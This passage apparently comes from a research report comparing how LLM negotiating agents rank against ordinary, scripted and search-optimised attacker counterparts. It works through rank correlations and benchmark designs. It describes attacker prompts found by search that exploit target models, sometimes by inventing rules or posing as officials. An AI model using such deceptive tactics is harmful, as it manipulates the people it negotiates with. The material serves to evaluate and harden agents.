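$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 34}{6 \times 35} = 1 - \frac{34}{35} \approx 0.03.$$

Wang and colleagues did not calculate rank correlations, so the ones given here for their six targets were calculated for this report from their published averages. The next table lists the correlations for all four games, and its last column recalculates them without the model that changed rank the most.

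| Game | Sum of $d^2$ | Correlation | Correlation without the model that moved most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | 34 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| First-price auction | 32 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Bilateral trade | 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Shared project | 44 | −0.26 | 0.30 |

Six models are too few for firm conclusions. With so few, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the correlation for the trade game does. For ultimatum bargaining, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.8 to 0.8, which includes both strong agreement and strong disagreement. Some of the ranks are also uncertain, because each average comes from only 20 negotiations.

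The attacker's surplus is also an imperfect measure of the quality of the target's deals. In the shared-project game, an attacker earns little when the two sides fail to fund the project, but then the target earns nothing either. Before the search, GPT-OSS-120B's attacker averaged only 14.50, which made GPT-OSS-120B look like the toughest target. Wang and colleagues don't report the targets' own surplus before the search, which would show whether it also got good deals.

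When exploitability is measured by the attacker's gain from the search instead of its final surplus, the ultimatum figure stays at 0.03, but the others change to −0.71 for the auction, 0.71 for trade and about −0.32 for the shared project. These figures are harder to interpret because both rankings depend on the attacker's starting average. If an attacker starts low by chance, the target looks better in the average-deal ranking and worse in the exploitability ranking. The auction also caps the attacker's surplus at 30. The attacker started at 4.45 against Kimi-K2 and could gain up to 25.55, while against Qwen3-32B it started at 14.49 and could gain only 15.51.

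### An ordinary counterpart that barely separated the models

The starting ranking in ultimatum bargaining depends on small differences. The ordinary attacker averaged 20.25 against GPT-5.2 and 22.00 against GLM-4.6, a total difference of 35 points over 20 negotiations. Seven 55–45 splits in place of even ones would account for this difference. Neighbouring targets in the ranking are only one or two such splits apart.

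The rankings are much more consistent across games after the search than before it. Ultimatum bargaining and bilateral trade give exactly the same order, with GPT-5.2 yielding the least, followed by Kimi-K2, GLM-4.6, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The shared project gives the same order except that GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2 swap places. Before the search, the rankings in these three games were nearly unrelated, with correlations between −0.26 and 0.09. The auction's final ranking agrees less with the others, with correlations of only 0.31 to 0.49.

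The search therefore seems to have found a lasting difference between these models that the ordinary attacker mostly missed. The low correlations are weak evidence that good negotiators are easy to exploit, because the ordinary attacker was too accommodating to show which models negotiate well. In trade, where it earned between 17.85 and 29.10 depending on the target, its results predicted the final ranking well. The auction is a counterexample, because the ordinary attacker's earnings varied nearly as widely there but hardly agreed with the final ranking.

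The most striking reversal is GPT-OSS-120B in the shared-project game, where the attacker's average against it went from the lowest of the six to the highest. A firm choosing a negotiator from the first set of results would have picked one that an attacker could persuade to pay for everything.

### GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2 change places

The ranking also depends on whose surplus it uses. After the search in ultimatum bargaining, GPT-5.2 gave its attacker slightly less than Kimi-K2 did but lost much more itself, an average of 13.10 compared with 2.40 for Kimi-K2.

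Wang and colleagues don't report how many negotiations ended in a deal, so the figure of about 13 deals in 20 for GPT-5.2, at an average loss of about 20, is inferred from the two surpluses. The published confidence interval supports it. If the attacker earned about 60 in each of 13 deals and nothing in the other seven negotiations, the interval would run from about 25.3 to 52.9, which almost exactly matches the published one. So GPT-5.2 seems to have refused a terrible offer about a third of the time and otherwise accepted a split close to 90–10. Kimi-K2 always made a deal, usually near its limit. Over the 20 negotiations, GPT-5.2 lost 262 in total and Kimi-K2 lost 48.

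The two rankings aren't equally reliable. GPT-5.2's interval for attacker surplus contains all of Kimi-K2's (40.99 to 43.81), so 20 negotiations are too few to tell which model gave its attacker less. The difference in their own losses is much clearer. If the inference about 13 deals is right, GPT-5.2's average surplus was probably between −18 and −8, and Kimi-K2's was between about −4 and −1.

A firm deploying the agent should care more about its own losses than about the attacker's surplus. Attacker surplus is still useful because it indicates how much a supplier could gain by looking for an exploit.

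GPT-5.2's losses would have been hard to predict from ordinary negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* sorts its nine models into three levels of capability. The weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group, which appears to include GPT-5.2, in 0.0%. Capability clearly helps a model avoid losses when nobody is trying to cause them. The games differ, but 0% in this one is far below GPT-5.2's rate of about 65% in the other.

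### A script that every model faces

TERMS-Bench separates negotiators much better than Wang and colleagues' ordinary attacker did. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's scripted counterparts, each of which has a hidden type made up of a reservation value, a level of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

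Software decides what the counterpart offers, accepts and rejects. If a selling counterpart with limit $r$ last asked for $p_{k-1}$, its next price is roughly

$$p_k = p_{k-1} - \lambda\,(p_{k-1} - r),$$

with some random noise added. The fraction $\lambda$ is higher when the counterpart is in a hurry and lower when the model under test has just made a large concession. Suppose a seller with a limit of 40 last asked for 80. At $\lambda = 0.3$ it would ask for 68 next, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ it would ask for 76. A language model then writes a message to go with the price, but it cannot change the price.

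Zhang and colleagues built six families of counterpart by changing the settings of these rules. Four vary how strongly the counterpart reacts to recent concessions and whether its wording reveals its stance. A fifth has very noisy prices and messages. Counterparts in the adversarial family usually have an aggressive stance. They send pressuring messages and react most strongly to concessions. For an aggressive counterpart, the setting that reduces $\lambda$ after a concession is 2.6 in this family and 1.0 in the mildest one. A model that gives way quickly to an adversarial counterpart therefore gets very little in return.

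Most models earned their lowest surplus against adversarial counterparts, but they almost never made deals that lost them money. Each model played 600 negotiations in which no price suited both sides, including 100 against adversarial counterparts. Twelve of the 13 models made no deals in these negotiations, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. By contrast, all six of Wang and colleagues' targets lost money on average against attackers that the search had optimised for ultimatum bargaining.

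The two studies tested different models, which may explain part of the contrast. But an attacker found by search can also do things the script cannot. The script never invents a rule or poses as an official. Its price only moves towards its limit, and it never walks away from a profitable offer. It also can't drop a tactic that fails on Claude and keep one that works on GPT, whereas the search selects the attacker's whole approach for its effect on one target.

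Scripts also have advantages. All 13 models faced the same 1,800 situations, so none had easier opponents than the others. Because the script's rules are known, Zhang and colleagues could also calculate a near-optimal strategy against it. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76% as much as that strategy. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a searched attacker, because the best possible attack is unknown.

The benchmark also shows that average rankings can be stable. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial prices with ones from Amazon products, the rankings of 11 models on the two versions had a correlation of 0.90. Rankings changed more when the researchers sorted the negotiations into five groups by difficulty. Harder negotiations had a narrower range of acceptable prices, more time pressure on the model and a more aggressive counterpart. In the four easier groups, the ranking correlated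 with the overall one at 0.92 to 0.96, but in the hardest group the correlation fell to 0.62. In that group, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first place to fifth and GLM-5.1 from second to ninth, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from fifth to first.

Some of these changes in rank may be noise, since a small difference in price is a large share of a narrow range. Still, the ranking starts to change under ordinary hard bargaining, before anyone has optimised an opponent against the models.

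A searched attacker might do well by exploiting how models react to wording. All 13 models earned less when the counterpart's wording revealed its stance than when it was noncommittal, even though the extra information should have helped them. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led models to concede too much and that pressure made them bargain badly. The drop was smallest for GPT-5.4, at 0.009 of the available gain, and largest for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, at 0.063. Claude, the best negotiator on average, was therefore also among the most sensitive to how the other side talked. A drop of 0.063 would still leave Claude, which earned 0.694 on average, ahead of GPT-5.4, which earned 0.531. An attacker free to write anything might widen the effect, but measuring by how much would require a search.

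### Stronger models take more without searching

A counterpart can take advantage of a weaker negotiator without searching for strategies that exploit it. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had more than 30 models play over 5,000 games that involved dividing items, bargaining over a treaty or choosing public projects to fund. They measured capability mainly by a model's LMArena Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Stronger models increased the joint gain and took more from weaker ones. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the capability range of today's leading models, so a firm using a good model could still be at a disadvantage against a better one.

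Calling a result exploitative requires a standard of fairness. A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses the Nash bargaining solution for its item and treaty games. This is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. On the price range from 40 to 80, it is 60, the price that maximises $(p-40)(80-p)$. Anything a stronger model gets beyond its share under this solution counts towards its exploitation score. For the project game, the standard is a rule that divides costs according to how much each party benefits. The thesis found the clearest signs of exploitation in the item and treaty games, whereas the project game was limited more by the difficulty of coordinating.

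Other studies have similar results. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that stronger models consistently got higher payoffs against weaker ones. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-4.1 mini. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also cites a demonstration by Anthropic in which employees' Claude agents traded real belongings, and the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less.

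These results matter for a search because the attacker also runs on a model. With a weak model, the search may find little and make every target look safe, while a strong model may owe part of its gains to ordinary negotiating skill. Wang and colleagues controlled for that skill by running the attacker on GPT-5.2 both before and after the search, so the improvement reflects the change in its prompt.

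Choosing the strongest available model as the attacker doesn't fully solve the first problem, because general capability only partly predicts who gets the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the top Gemini model captured 67% of the surplus when it bought from other companies' top models, while the top Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to them. Changing the seller to another company's model shifted the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Replacing the GPT-5.2 buyer facing a GPT-5.2 seller with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share by less than 3 points.

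Training can also matter more than general capability. The mid-sized Qwen buyer that Liu and colleagues trained on Amazon products earned far more than GPT-5.4 did against the same seller. Extra reasoning is a less dependable way to strengthen an attacker. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that it did not reliably improve bargaining results, and that a more capable model did not always do better in the most competitive games.

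The choice of attacker could also have affected Wang and colleagues' ranking. GPT-5.2 gave up the least in three of the four games and the second least in the other, but it was the only target that faced an attacker running on the same model. GPT-5.2 may be unusually hard to exploit, or the attacker may just be bad at exploiting its own model. Repeating the searches with a Claude or Gemini attacker would help distinguish these explanations.

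### What a fair ranking needs

Every target model should face the same search budget, counted in both prompts and negotiations per prompt. Wang and colleagues used the same search settings for all six models. Even with equal budgets, one search may by chance find a strong attack that another misses, so it would be better to run several independent searches per target. If results vary as much between searches against the same model as they do between models, the ranking is unreliable.

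The winning attackers then need to be retested in fresh negotiations, because the search picks them partly for lucky scores. Wang and colleagues did this too, but 20 negotiations per target are enough to detect only large differences. Detecting the gap of 3.3 in attacker surplus between GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2 would take about 310 negotiations with each model, assuming that the gap is real and the results vary as much as before. A good chance of detecting it would require about twice as many. Some of the fresh negotiations should use new private values.

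Several attacker models, including models from different companies and at least one trained to negotiate, should search for strategies against every target. The target's score should come from the attacker that does the most damage. Picking the most damaging attacker again favours lucky results, so the researchers should pick it before running the fresh negotiations.

Reports should give both parties' surplus before and after the search. Readers need the target's starting surplus to compare its average deals with its losses under attack. For GPT-5.2, the final surplus would show how much it lost when it agreed to a deal, which its refusals otherwise obscure. Researchers also need a result for the most damaging attacker against each target. The Microsoft team's loss rates don't provide this because they are averaged over thousands of strategies.

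Model rankings also depend on the instructions the models were given. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the patience stated in the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in surplus division that the experiment's design could explain. Wang and colleagues' protective rules also changed how their target models ranked. In ultimatum bargaining, GPT-OSS-120B had the largest average loss without the rules and the second-highest profit with them, though this was against the old attacker rather than a newly optimised one. A firm would learn most from testing models with the instructions and software checks it plans to use.

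The 13 models in TERMS-Bench would be a good starting point because their average results differ clearly. Searching against all of them in one game would take 15,600 negotiations per attacker model (60 prompts per target and 20 negotiations per prompt), or 46,800 for three attacker models. With 13 targets, a correlation of about 0.56 would be enough to distinguish agreement between the two rankings from chance.
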